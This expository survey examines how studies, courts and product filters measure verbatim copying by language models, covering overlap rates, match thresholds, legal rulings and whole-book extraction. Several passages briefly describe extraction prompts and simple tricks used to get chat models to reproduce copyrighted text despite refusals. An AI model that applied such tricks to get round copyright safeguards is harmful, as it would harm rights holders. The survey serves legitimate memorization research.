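The overlap rate is the share of an output's characters that lie inside matches of at least 50 characters. For each position in the output, the researchers find the longest run starting there that also occurs in the corpus. The program searches for tokens and then converts each match into characters, so a match can miss a few characters at either end.

An output may also match the web because the user supplied the text. One of their examples is a request for an essay about a well-known saying on insanity, which the model will naturally quote. The researchers therefore subtract from the length of each match the longest run of characters that it shares with the prompt. For a character at position i, let Lᵢ be the greatest length that remains among all the matches containing it. The overlap rate is the share of the output's n characters for which Lᵢ is at least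 50:

overlap rate = (1/n) × Σ 1[Lᵢ ≥ 50]

Suppose a prompt contains a 70-character saying and the model repeats it. If the match with the web is 110 characters long, subtracting those 70 leaves 40, and none of the match counts. If the match is 130 characters long, 60 remain, and all 130 characters count, including the 70 from the prompt. The subtraction also raises the threshold slightly for other matches, because almost any two pieces of English share a few letters in a row, so a match of exactly 50 characters will usually fail.

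The same rate can come from many short matches or one long one. In a 3,000-character answer, a 10% overlap could be five unrelated 60-character phrases or a single copied paragraph of 300 characters. Aerni and colleagues therefore also report how many outputs contain a match of at least a given length.

### What the models reproduced

The average share of a model's text that overlapped with the web ranged from about 7% for Google's Gemini 1.5 models to just over 15% for Claude 3 Opus. All the Claude and Llama models exceeded 10%. The rates were similar in the real conversations, although those conversations were with older models.

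Nearly every output contained a match of 30 characters, but only about one in 40 contained a match of 100, and about one in 10,000 contained a match of 1,000. The study covers roughly 50,000 outputs, so the last figure comes from about five outputs.

Expository writing had three to ten times as much overlap as creative writing, depending on the model. Encyclopedia articles averaged more than 27% overlap. Half of the short stories had no match of 50 characters, while half of the travel blog posts had an overlap above 5%. Recommendation letters and statements of purpose also ranked high, ahead of news about recent events. Both are formulaic genres in which human writers also borrow one another's phrases.

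An output can combine text from several pages. In a tutorial on changing a tyre, the advice on jacking up the car matched one website and the advice on removing the wheel nuts matched another. In the most extreme cases, nearly all of an answer consisted of matching passages like these.

The longest matches for the 11 models range from 219 to 1,170 characters. Eight of them are program code or configuration files, although none of the prompts explicitly asked for code. In a tutorial, Claude 3 Haiku reproduced 1,024 characters of web server settings. A match that long, including the original comments, is unlikely to be a coincidence, even though programmers often copy such settings from one another. The longest match is a prose passage of 1,170 characters from Wikipedia, which Claude 3 Opus reproduced when asked for an encyclopedia article about black holes.

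Some matches are quotations, which a news article or review may properly contain, but the overlap rate still includes them. Correct attribution would make them harmless, but the models did not always provide it. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet misattributed a sentence from OpenAI's founding announcement to Elon Musk.

### Stock phrases and memorized passages

A 50-character match may be just a stock phrase, as Aerni and colleagues concede. They describe the line between common language and problematic copying as fuzzy and subjective. In one of their examples, Llama 3.1 8B wrote "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", which anybody might write. In another, GPT-4o wrote "frequency of the microwaves matches the natural f", which occurs on only a handful of web pages.

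The researchers also list ten randomly chosen 50-character matches for each model, and many are clichés. In one from Claude 3 Haiku, the sun is setting and "casting long shadows", and one from GPT-4o mini describes a sunset with a warm orange glow. Others state facts that leave little room for variation, such as the date of the Chernobyl disaster. A model could produce either kind without having memorized any particular page.

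They reply mainly by comparing the models with people. They collected 1,000 short stories and 1,000 explanations from the two Reddit forums, and 4,388 film reviews from IMDb, a film website. All appeared in 2024, after the corpus ends, so a text could not match simply because the corpus already contained it. The models wrote on the same subjects.

The median overlap for human writing was zero for all three kinds of text. The medians for the models were as high as 7.5%, and were zero only for stories by the GPT models. The researchers also took one matched 50-character snippet from every text that contained a suitable one, which gave them 34,268 snippets from roughly 50,000 model outputs and 2,027 from roughly 6,400 human texts. So about two-thirds of the model outputs and a third of the human texts had a suitable match, although the two sets had different mixes of tasks.

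The film reviews are an exception, because people's average overlap was above 7% even though most reviews had none. The researchers checked the 135 reviews with an overlap of at least 80% and found that 101 copied older IMDb reviews and 21 copied reviews from other websites. They attribute the high average to this plagiarism. But those 135 reviews are 3.1% of the total, so even if all were copied in full, they would add at most 3.1 percentage points to a simple average. The rest must come from reviews with less overlap, which the researchers did not check in this way. Some of those may be partly plagiarized, and others may simply contain many common phrases about films.

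The comparison shows convincingly that the models repeat existing wording more often than people do. It is weaker evidence that they have memorized passages, because models tend to produce predictable wording and would probably use more clichés than people even without memorization.

The study's measurements of predictability also suggest that most of the models' matches were not rare passages that people would be unlikely to write themselves. The researchers calculated the perplexity of matched and unmatched snippets, where lower values mean more predictable text. The models' outputs had a median of 282 for matched snippets and 370 for unmatched ones. Matched snippets from human texts had a median of 278, almost the same as the models', whereas one might expect rare passages to be less predictable. This is only a hint, because the human matches include plagiarized reviews and the model used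 to calculate perplexity was very small.

In a second comparison, the researchers asked for news articles about real events from before the models' training cutoffs, such as the 2017 British election, and about later events that the training data could not have covered. The overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events, which the researchers take as evidence that memorization contributes substantially to it.

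It probably does, but the corpus also contains many articles about the 2017 election and none about events in 2024. A human reporter writing afresh about the election would also match more of the corpus, because so many people have already described the same facts. Each group had only 20 prompts, and some of those about later events asked for fictional articles. The result for later events also shows that news prose reaches about half the usual overlap even when the model has no article about the event to copy.

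The other reply, which points to the few very long matches, is much stronger. Common phrases cannot explain a 1,170-character match with a Wikipedia article. These matches show that memorized passages do appear in answers to ordinary requests, but that long ones are rare. The overlap rate can be higher or lower than the share of a model's output that is memorized, because it includes stock phrases that the model did not copy from any particular source and misses copies of pages that the corpus lacks.

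### Asking a model to be original

Aerni and colleagues also tested whether system prompts, the instructions a developer places before the user's message, could reduce the copying. One was a general assistant prompt adapted from the one Anthropic used for Claude 3 Opus. The other told the model to write completely original text, so that nobody could take a few words of it and find them online. To save money, they ran this test on only the 11 small tasks, leaving out the stories, the simple explanations and the reviews.

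The general prompt lowered the overlap rate a little, but matches above about 100 characters were as common as before. The specific prompt lowered the rate from about 16% to about 6% for the Llama models, and by at least three percentage points for the GPT and Claude models. It also made the longer matches rarer, though models still occasionally reproduced passages of 600 to 700 characters.

A developer could therefore cut the overlap rate by more than half and still have a model that sometimes copies a long passage. The instruction about a few words online describes almost exactly what the rate measures, and a model can follow it by rewording its phrases. The rate is thus a poor way to judge a safeguard unless somebody also reports the longest matches.

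Training can have the reverse effect. *ParaPO* (2025) describes a method for training models to avoid verbatim copying, and compares overlaps of five and 11 words in creative writing. For one model, the 11-word overlap fell from 16.8 to 12.3, while the five-word overlap hardly changed. If only five-word matches had been counted, the training would have seemed to do almost nothing. Eleven English words come to about 55 to 60 characters, which is close to the 2024 study's threshold of 50.

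Fewer matches do not necessarily mean better or more original writing. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) compares people's judgements of creativity with how rare each expression's word sequences are. Most expressions with very rare sequences were not judged creative, though some with familiar sequences were. In text from two OLMo models, the more unusual expressions were less likely to make sense in context. The researchers found no such effect in human writing.

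### Later studies that use other lengths

*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* revisits the question with models whose complete training data is public, so a search can cover all of it. It again sets the match length at 50 tokens, and reports the share of outputs with at least one match. The table gives the range across four pairs of model and training corpus.

| What the model received | Outputs with a 50-token match |
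|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| A sentence close to the subjects of the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| Nothing | 1.9–41.4% |

The researchers used only sentences that did not occur whole in the training data. With these prompts, long copies were about as uncommon as in the 2024 study. Surprisingly, OLMo 3 produced long copies in 41.4% of its outputs when given no prompt (last row), more than four times as often as after real prefixes. Among a hundred of the outputs with the longest matches, 72 were coding exercises or other code.

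To compare ordinary prompts with attacks, the researchers divide the result p for an ordinary prompt by the sum of p and the result c for a real prefix:

propensity = p / (p + c)

A score of 0.5 means that both kinds of input produce the same amount of copying. OLMo 3 without a prompt scores 41.4 / (41.4 + 9.0), or 0.82. The two kinds of sentence score between 0.035 and 0.22. Two models with the same score may copy very different amounts, because the score reflects only relative amounts.

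These models only continue text and were not trained as chatbots, so the results do not directly correct the 2024 figures, but they do help assess the stock-phrase objection. The new sentences shared a run of 6.5 to 8 tokens with the training data on average, and 49 at most. In the outputs that followed them, the longest match averaged 13 to 18 tokens. Fifty characters of English are about 12 to 15 tokens, so the 2024 threshold is close to the longest match in an average output.

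Other researchers have moved the threshold down instead. *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation* (2026), which deals with imitating the style of particular authors, adapts the overlap rate to a minimum of 25 characters. For N outputs, where gᵢ is an output and Uᵢ(t) is the set of its characters inside matches of at least t characters, the formula is:

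OR@t = (100/N) × Σ |Uᵢ(t)| / |gᵢ|

With t = 50, this measure is the 2024 rate as a percentage, except that it subtracts nothing for the prompt. A threshold of 25 characters, or about five words, is more reasonable here because the study searches the texts used to train the imitation, including those by the author in question, and accidental matches are less likely in a smaller collection. The same threshold would be useless against ten terabytes of web text, where almost everything matches for 30 characters. The study also reports the longest copied run, which helps to tell a borrowed phrase from a copied passage.

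### Counting copies in chat logs for a lawsuit

The largest searches of real conversations come from the copyright case that The New York Times and other news publishers brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) reports that its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 verbatim copies of the publishers' articles, a rate of 0.00012%. The longest copies any of the experts found were 29 and 43 words long. At four tokens to three words, the 29-word copy is about 39 tokens long and would fail the 50-token rule.

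The 0.00012% reported by OpenAI's expert is not comparable to the 7% to 15% in the 2024 study. The expert looked only for the publishers' articles, while Aerni and colleagues looked for anything on the web. The expert's figure is also a share of conversations, many of which had nothing to do with news, whereas the overlap rate in the 2024 study is a share of characters.

The publishers dispute the evidence too. In *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (2026), The New York Times asks the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations, alleging that OpenAI failed to preserve other logs. In March 2026, a judge ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million, which predate its filter against regurgitation, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Such a filter lowers the number of copies in the logs without changing what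 the model has memorized. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026) mentions 68 alleged copies in 108 million conversations, presumably the two sets combined. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reported that the publishers were still waiting for a ruling at the start of November.

A short minimum raises such a count, as Microsoft's figures show. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims* that 59,545 of 8.2 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot shared at least 16 words with the publishers' news content. That is 0.73%, about 6,000 times OpenAI's rate. Sixteen words are only about 80 to 85 characters, and they may be a politician's quotation that many newspapers printed. The rates may also differ because Copilot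 can look up web pages while it answers and repeat text from them.

### One answer measured with several thresholds

An invented example shows how much the choice of threshold matters. Suppose a chatbot writes a 1,000-character answer, and a search finds five separate runs of text in it that also appear on the web. The runs are 35, 60, 90, 140 and 220 characters long, and none of them shares any text with the prompt.

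At 50 characters, the run of 35 drops out and the other four remain:

(60 + 90 + 140 + 220) / 1,000 = 51%

The result at 50 tokens depends on how many characters those tokens contain. The table uses 127 characters, the average in the Pile; 175, the midpoint of the 150 to 200 that Aerni and colleagues give; and 250, the figure Nasr and colleagues gave in 2025.

| Shortest match that counts | Runs that count | Overlap |
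|---|---|---|
| 25 characters | 35, 60, 90, 140, 220 | 54.5% |
| 50 characters | 60, 90, 140, 220 | 51% |
| 50 tokens, if they equal 127 characters | 140, 220 | 36% |
| 50 tokens, if they equal 175 characters | 220 | 22% |
| 50 tokens, if they equal 250 characters | None | 0% |

The same answer counts as half copied or not copied at all, depending on the rule. Three of the five results come from the same rule, with different assumptions about token length. With a limit of 160 characters, which appears in German copyright law, 22% of the answer would count as copied.

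A study that reports the share of outputs with at least one match would count the whole answer once at every threshold up to 220 characters, whether or not the answer contained the other runs.

This example has unusually long matches. In the 2024 study, the drop from 50 characters to 50 tokens would be much steeper. Only about 2.5% of the outputs contain a match of 100 characters, and the rest would have zero overlap at any longer threshold. Even if that 2.5% were copied in full, the average overlap could not be much above 2.5%, and it must be lower because most of those outputs also contain other text.

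### Which percentages can be compared

The safest comparisons are within the 2024 study. Its rates for different models come from the same prompts, corpus and threshold, so it is fair to conclude that Claude 3 Opus repeated more existing text than Gemini 1.5 did. It is also fair to compare people with models writing on the same subject, and to compare results on the same tasks with and without a system prompt. The rates for WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M are only a rough check, because both the models and the requests were different.

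Comparisons between studies need more care. The table sets out what some of the published percentages measure.

| Study | Percentage of | Shortest match | Text searched | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, model trained on original C4 | Generated tokens | 50 tokens | Training data | 1.6–1.9% |
| Nasr and colleagues, open models | Generated tokens | 50 tokens | Reference corpus | 0.03–1.4% |
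| Nasr and colleagues, ChatGPT under attack | Generated tokens | 50 tokens | Reference corpus | About 3% |
| Aerni and colleagues | Generated characters | 50 characters | Reference corpus | 7–15% |
| *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, sentence prompts | Outputs | 50 tokens | Training data | 0.4–2.8% |

The first three rows are roughly comparable because they measure the same thing with the same minimum length, though differences in tokenizers and in the text searched still affect them. The last two rows are not comparable with those three or with each other.

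If a match had to be 50 tokens long, the copying rate in chatbots' answers to ordinary requests would be at most about 2.5%. That is below the 3% that the attack on ChatGPT achieved, and the actual rate would probably be far below it. The table shows a rate several times higher for ordinary requests than for the attack because the ordinary-request figure is based on matches of 50 characters, while the attack figure is based on matches of 50 tokens.

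Aerni and colleagues published the models' outputs and the matches they found, so anyone can calculate the exact figure for a threshold of 127, 175 or 200 characters on the same text.

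## Lengths taken from copyright rules and product filters

Researchers use the 50-token rule to exclude coincidences. Other minimum lengths come from guidelines on quotation, a German law on uploads and a filter in a coding assistant. These are meant instead to pick out copies that somebody may object to. An author may object to one striking line, while nobody minds if a model recites a whole software licence.

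### Fifty words, with gaps allowed

In *Copyright Violations and Large Language Models*, Karamolegkou, Li and colleagues (2023) tested how much of well-known books and coding problems models would reproduce. The copyright rules they discuss set no fixed number of words, so they looked at common practice and found recommended limits of 25 to 1,000 words for quotations from books. They adopted a limit of 50 words, which was common for chapters, magazines, journals and teaching material.

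They did not require the 50 words to be in one unbroken run. They counted the words in the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with any number of other words in between. Let L(i, j) be its length for the first i words of the output and the first j words of the book:

L(i, j) = L(i−1, j−1) + 1, if output word i and book word j are the same

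L(i, j) = the larger of L(i−1, j) and L(i, j−1), if they differ

L is 0 when either text is empty. One of the paper's examples is GPT-3.5's attempt at the opening of *The Girl with the Dragon Tattoo*. The first eight words are correct: "It happened every year, was almost a ritual". The model's text then differs from the book's, so the longest unbroken run is eight words. The common subsequence of the two printed excerpts has 11 words, because it also includes "was", "the" and "flower", which occur later in both in that order.

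Such accidental matches add up in longer texts. Roughly one in 20 words of English prose is "the", so two unrelated passages of 1,000 words have a common subsequence of about 50 words from "the" alone. A score of 50 is therefore good evidence of copying only if the texts are short.

Karamolegkou and colleagues gave open models the first 50 tokens of a text, and asked GPT-3.5 and Claude direct questions, such as what the first page of a book was. For books, open models with fewer than 60 billion parameters scored below 50 words on average, while GPT-3.5 and Claude scored above 50. Books with more editions and reader reviews had higher scores. They also tested 1,826 problem descriptions from LeetCode, a programming practice site. The paper gives two conflicting figures, about a quarter and about a third, for the share of descriptions from which models reproduced more than 50 words.

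The researchers judged from the averages that open models were "safe for now", but drew no legal conclusions. A model that reproduces 30 words on average can still reproduce several hundred from one famous novel, and a copyright claim would concern that novel.

### 160 characters, from a law about uploads

Mueller, Görge and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs and Memorization*, object that common practice is not a legal basis for using protected text in Europe, and that copyright law varies too much between countries for a single worldwide threshold. The team, which included legal scholars, looked for a threshold in European law instead.

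European copyright law has no minimum length either. It protects even a short extract from a novel if the extract expresses the author's own creativity. Mueller and colleagues took their 160-character threshold from the German Copyright Service Provider Act, which covers platforms where users post content. If a post reproduces up to 160 characters of a text, the law presumes, under certain further conditions, that an exception such as the one for quotation applies. This presumption doesn't cover longer extracts, so Mueller and colleagues treated every match above 160 characters as a presumed infringement.

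This argument has two gaps. First, the German rule covers what people post on platforms, and a chatbot's answer is not a user's upload. Outside such a platform, the rule does not presume even a 100-character copy to be lawful. Second, a copy that loses the presumption of lawfulness is not necessarily unlawful, and a 300-character quotation in a review may be legal. Mueller and colleagues partly allow for these gaps by calling their matches "potential" infringements.

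160 characters of English is about 30 words or 40 tokens by OpenAI's rule of thumb, so this threshold is shorter than both 50 words and 50 tokens. The researchers took the figure from the law, but they also checked that it was long enough to rule out coincidence. They cite the 2023 finding by Nasr and colleagues that chance matches in news articles did not exceed about 100 characters.

### How Mueller and colleagues matched and counted text

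An exact search would miss a copied passage if the model had changed "colour" to "color". Mueller and colleagues therefore allowed single words to differ, as long as the two words before each difference matched. By this rule, "one green apple" matches "one green banana" but not "two green bananas". In principle, every third word could differ. They read the least certain matches and judged them all to be copies. When they tried allowing two different words in a row, they got false positives.

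This method found 31,747 matches longer than 160 characters. An exact search, which requires every word to be the same, found 20,811, about a third fewer.

The researchers tested seven chat models on 20 copyrighted books and 20 in the public domain. In all 1,147 prompts, they asked for as much of the original text as possible. Most prompts were plain requests, such as one for the full first chapter. Others used simple tricks, such as asking the model to replace every "a" with "4" or to pretend that the year was 2090.

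For a set of books C, they added up the lengths of all the matches s and divided by the number of books:

reproduction rate = (1/|C|) × Σ |s|

Dividing the rate for copyrighted books by the rate for public-domain books shows how differently a model treats the two. The table gives averages over 25 or 30 runs.

| Model | Characters per copyrighted book | Characters per public-domain book | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
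| GPT-4 | 774.5 | 33,034.1 | 0.023 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 697.2 | 1,898.7 | 0.367 |
| Vicuna (13B) | 521.7 | 3,446.8 | 0.151 |
| GPT-3.5 | 61.5 | 2,716.0 | 0.023 |
| Luminous (70B) | 6.2 | 217.8 | 0.028 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 3.6 | 158.5 | 0.022 |
| OpenGPT-X (7B) | 0.3 | 0.0 | – |

The formula can count overlapping passages from different prompts more than once, so these figures don't measure the amount of distinct text. By this measure, GPT-4 still reproduced over 40 times as much from public-domain books as from copyrighted ones. Public-domain books probably occur more often in training data, which explains some of the gap, but GPT-4 also often refused requests, citing copyright. GPT-3.5 refused even more requests, including at least 35% of those for public-domain text.

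The low figure for copyrighted books is therefore poor evidence about what GPT-4 has memorized. Its refusals were also unreliable. In about 3% of the answers the researchers examined for mixed behaviour, GPT-4 refused to provide a text and then produced more than 160 characters of it.

Alpaca, Luminous and OpenGPT-X reproduced text from the copyrighted books, but their excerpts almost never exceeded 160 characters. With a threshold of 50 characters, they would have looked less different from the other models.

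### Fifty tokens in a US ruling

Courts have not adopted any of these lengths as a general limit. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books without permission. The *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) describes tests by each side's expert.

Meta's expert used prompts designed to extract training data but could not get any model to produce more than 50 "words and punctuation marks" from the authors' books. The authors' expert tested the Llama model most prone to regurgitation, and it produced 50 words and punctuation marks in 60% of tests. She also testified that Llama could not reproduce "any significant percentage" of the books.

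The judge equates words and punctuation marks with tokens, although 50 tokens of English are usually only about 38 words. Later in the ruling, the judge gives the limit as "50 words". The judge also does not explain whether the tests allowed longer matches. If they checked only the next 50 tokens, as the 2022 prefix test does, they could not have found a longer match.

A 50-token match would usually count as successful extraction in the research literature, and the plaintiffs' expert reported one in 60% of tests. The judge nevertheless found that Llama could not produce enough of the books "to matter". These conclusions are compatible because the judge was considering fair use, a US defence that depends heavily on whether a copy harms the market for the original, and readers will not use 50-token excerpts as a substitute for a novel. Meta had also trained its models not to repeat memorized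 text, so the tests measured what the finished models would output.

The US Copyright Office's summary of *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* reports that Llama "did not regurgitate any works" but omits the short passages that the experts obtained.

The judge ruled for Meta on the training claim, but stressed that the decision covered only these thirteen authors and the evidence they had presented. In *Order Granting Meta's Motion for Partial Summary Judgment*, the US District Court for the Northern District of California also ruled for Meta on a related claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. A claim that Meta had distributed the books while downloading them remained open. In May 2026, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, *Kadrey et. Al. v. Meta Platforms Inc*, still listed the case as active.

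### Fifteen words in a German ruling

A Munich court found copyright infringement in much shorter passages. GEMA, a German organization that manages music rights, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. With web search turned off, its lawyers had asked GPT-4 and GPT-4o for the lyrics using simple questions, such as what a song's chorus was. In November 2025 the court ruled mostly for GEMA (LG München I, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*, 2025).

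For five of the songs, the answers contained so much of the lyrics that the court had no doubt about the copying. For the other four, it examined particular passages. GPT had reproduced the 25-word chorus of "36 Grad" and the first four lines of "Männer", which have 15 words in total, but had invented much of the surrounding text. The court held that copyright protected each passage on its own, because the rhymes, repetition and choice of words were original.

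With spaces, the "Männer" passage has about 107 characters and the "36 Grad" chorus about 131. Both are below the 160 characters that Mueller and colleagues took from German law, so neither would have counted under their measure. The chorus of a third song, "Es schneit", is longer, but the model changed its punctuation, so a search that compares every character would have split it into smaller pieces.

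The court did treat length as evidence of memorization. It said that when the training data are known, comparing them with the output can prove memorization if the prompts are simple and the text is long enough. It named no minimum, but ruled out chance because of the length and complexity of the lyrics.

A fifteen-word match found by searching the whole web would be weak evidence. Here GEMA had asked for one particular song each time, so the answer had only one text to match, as with the planted secrets of 2018. OpenAI also did not dispute that the songs were in its training data.

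OpenAI argued that GEMA had provoked the answers. To show how a user could do this, it gave the chatbot 13 puzzles, such as finding another word for "without breath" or multiplying six by six. The answers made up 13 words from the choruses of two of the songs. That is nearly as many words as in the "Männer" passage, but it is not evidence of memorization, because the puzzles supplied the words. The court replied that GEMA's simple questions were nothing like these puzzles.

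The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in its models and in their answers. It rejected a separate claim that OpenAI had violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing distorted lyrics to them. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* listed the case in June 2026 as pending before the Higher Regional Court in Munich, so the ruling may still change.

### How often Copilot recited code

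Companies also need a minimum match length when they want to warn users about copied text. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, suggests code as a programmer types. Before adding such a warning, GitHub (2021) studied how often Copilot repeated code from its training data. The study covered 453,780 Python suggestions from a trial with nearly 300 employees.

A program first looked for matches of at least 60 "words", counting every bracket and punctuation mark as a word and ignoring spaces and line breaks. Code that the user had already typed could count toward the 60. An average line has about ten such words, so 60 is about six lines, but one example has 100 in a single line of symbols. The study explains that the cutoff had to be somewhere and that shorter matches would rarely be of much interest. Most of the interesting cases were well above 60.

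The program flagged 473 suggestions, about one in a thousand. The author then sorted them by hand:

| Step | Suggestions left |
|---|---|
| All Python suggestions | 453,780 |
| Match of at least 60 "words" | 473 |
| Without near-repeats of the same case | 185 |
| Without repetitive text, standard lists and routine code | 41 |

Even a fairly long match in code often has an explanation other than recitation. The author removed 144 of the 185 distinct cases because they were, for example, lists of prime numbers or the usual way to do a common task, and counted only the remaining 41 as recitation. That is about one for every ten weeks in which an employee used Copilot for Python.

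All 41 recitations matched code in at least ten files, and 35 matched code in more than a hundred. One was the GNU General Public License, which appeared about 700,000 times in the training data. Copilot mostly recited near the beginning of a file, when it had little of the user's own code to work from. GitHub soon changed Copilot to wait for more text before making suggestions, so the recitation rate may have fallen.

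### Copilot's 150-character filter

GitHub's *Preview* (2022) describes an option, added in June 2022, to block suggestions of 150 characters or more that match public code, ignoring spaces. GitHub's information for business customers now gives about the same length, 65 lexemes or about 150 characters. A lexeme is a basic unit of code, such as a name, a number or a bracket. Lexemes average just over two characters here because so many are single symbols.

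The main documentation is less clear. GitHub writes there that Copilot compares "suggestions and the surrounding code of about 150 characters" with an index of public repositories. This could mean that the suggestion and the surrounding code total about 150 characters, in which case the filter could block a short suggestion that completes a longer match.

In most versions of Copilot, the blocking option also hides near matches, according to GitHub's page on settings. Users who allow matches instead get links to the matching code and its licence, if there is one. GitHub reports that matches typically occur in less than 1% of suggestions. This is consistent with the 2021 study's figure of one in a thousand, but the study searched Copilot's training data, while the filter searches public code on GitHub using an index that the company updates every few months.

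This difference limits what the filter can reveal about memorization. The index may contain code written after the model's training ended, which the model cannot have memorized. It also leaves out private code and anything that disappeared from GitHub before the last update, even if the model trained on it.

### Legal and product lengths as evidence of memorization

A match that exceeds one of these lengths is evidence of memorization only if coincidence is unlikely, and a law or product setting cannot establish that. The news-article test suggests that coincidence is unlikely for 160 characters of a novel. It may be quite likely for 150 characters of routine code, and for 50 words with gaps the likelihood depends on how much text the researchers compared.

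A model that produces no such matches may still have memorized the text, because it may refuse the request, a filter may hide the answer, or the copied passages may be just under the limit. The two court rulings also show that a finding about copyright does not settle whether the output counts as extraction. Many researchers would accept 50 tokens as proof of extraction, but in the California case that was too few to affect the outcome. The Munich court found that 15 words were enough for infringement, though the usual 50-token rule would probably have excluded them.

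## Whole books, 2025 and 2026, measured in long near-verbatim passages

If a model reproduced an entire novel but changed one comma in every sentence, a search for exact 50-token matches would find very little. This weakness matters most in copyright disputes, where the question is usually how much of a particular book a model can reproduce. Studies from 2025 and 2026 therefore measure how much of a whole book can be extracted, and several allow small differences. They build on two earlier changes to the prefix-and-suffix test, which were to accept approximate copies and to report a probability instead of a yes-or-no result.

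### Scoring approximate copies

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense*, built a filter that stopped GPT-Neo from completing any run of ten tokens that occurred at least ten times in the Pile. The model still often produced nearly the same passage with different punctuation, a misspelling or "&" in place of "and". GitHub's Copilot, with its own 150-character filter switched on, reproduced a software licence in one suggestion but wrote "redistribut" for "redistribute".

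The researchers used two scores to measure how close such copies are. One is BLEU, which originally served to evaluate machine translation. It compares short word sequences in the output with those in the original:

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words in the output that also occur in the original, p₂ is the same share for two-word sequences, and so on up to p₄. B lowers the score if the output is shorter than the original and is 1 otherwise. A perfect copy scores 1.

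The other score is edit similarity, which the 2021 deduplication study also used. Here each edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character:

edit similarity = 1 − (edits / length)

A 200-character passage with one missing comma has an edit similarity of 0.995.

Ippolito and colleagues used BLEU alone to classify continuations, counting one as memorized if it scored above 0.75. They chose this cutoff by reading examples. In a 50-word continuation, one wrong word in the middle gives a score of about 0.95. Four wrong words, well spread out, give about 0.79 and five give about 0.73, so a continuation with roughly one wrong word in twelve still counts as memorized.

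When the researchers repeated the 2022 prefix test with this cutoff, they found up to twice as many memorized passages as exact matching had. They warn that a person might not consider every passage above 0.75 a copy, and that some obvious copies score far lower. For example, they got Copilot to reproduce a well-known function from the video game Quake with its variable names in French.

### The chance of seeing a passage at least once

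Greedy decoding can also miss a memorized passage because of a single token, as Nasr and colleagues suspected in 2023. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model prompted with the first 50 tokens of a training passage. Under greedy decoding, the model got the next 36 tokens right. The correct 37th token was only its second choice, so it chose a wrong token and never got back to the original text. The output differed from the original in 16% of its tokens, so even a test that accepted differences of up to 10%, like Google's, would have missed it.

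The researchers fed the model the whole passage and read off the probability it gave each correct token, without generating any text. Multiplying the probabilities of the suffix's 50 tokens gives the chance that sampling would produce the exact suffix. For this passage, the chance was 16.2%, with each token drawn from the 40 most probable.

If q is this probability, the chance of missing the suffix in one attempt is 1 − q, and the chance of missing it in n independent attempts is (1 − q)ⁿ. So the chance of seeing it at least once is:

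P(at least once) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each attempt succeeds with probability q = 0.162, the chance of at least one success in six attempts is 1 − 0.838⁶, or about 65%. With seventeen attempts, it is just over 95%. The researchers checked the formula by generating 1,000 continuations of each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the results agreed with it.

Hayes and colleagues do not say how many attempts should count as realistic, because that depends on what is at stake. A developer might not mind if a model outputs a stock phrase once in ten attempts, but might find the same rate unacceptable for a credit card number, which a thief can check by other means.

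This method adds a minimum probability to the minimum length, and the same minimum probability is stricter for longer passages. If a study requires a probability of at least 0.1% for the whole suffix, the tokens in a 50-token suffix must average about 87% each, and those in a 100-token suffix about 93%.

### Sliding a window through a book

In a 2025 study, Cooper and colleagues applied this calculation to 200 books and 14 open models. They took a window of 100 tokens, used the first 50 as the prefix and the last 50 as the suffix, and calculated the suffix's probability. Then they moved the window forward by ten characters and repeated the calculation. *The Great Gatsby*, with 270,870 characters, needed about 27,000 windows.

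A suffix counted as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, or one success in a thousand attempts on average. The researchers then calculated what share of the book's characters lay inside at least one extracted suffix:

coverage = characters inside at least one extracted suffix / characters in the book

The measure uses tokens to determine whether a passage counts and characters to determine how much of the book it covers. It also avoids the inflated totals that come from counting overlapping 50-token strings separately. For example, two extracted suffixes of 200 characters each, starting ten characters apart, cover 210 characters, but counting them separately would give 400.

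By this measure, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 96.3% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The table shows how the results change when a suffix needs a higher probability to count as memorized. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, the first-named plaintiff in *Kadrey v. Meta*.

| Model | Book | Probability of at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
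|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

All three models had both books in their training data. Changing the probability threshold can more than halve the result for *Harry Potter* in Llama 3.1 but hardly affects the contrast with *Sandman Slim*. Most of the 200 books had coverage below 2%. The researchers picked half of them at random and the rest by hand, including popular titles and books by the plaintiffs.

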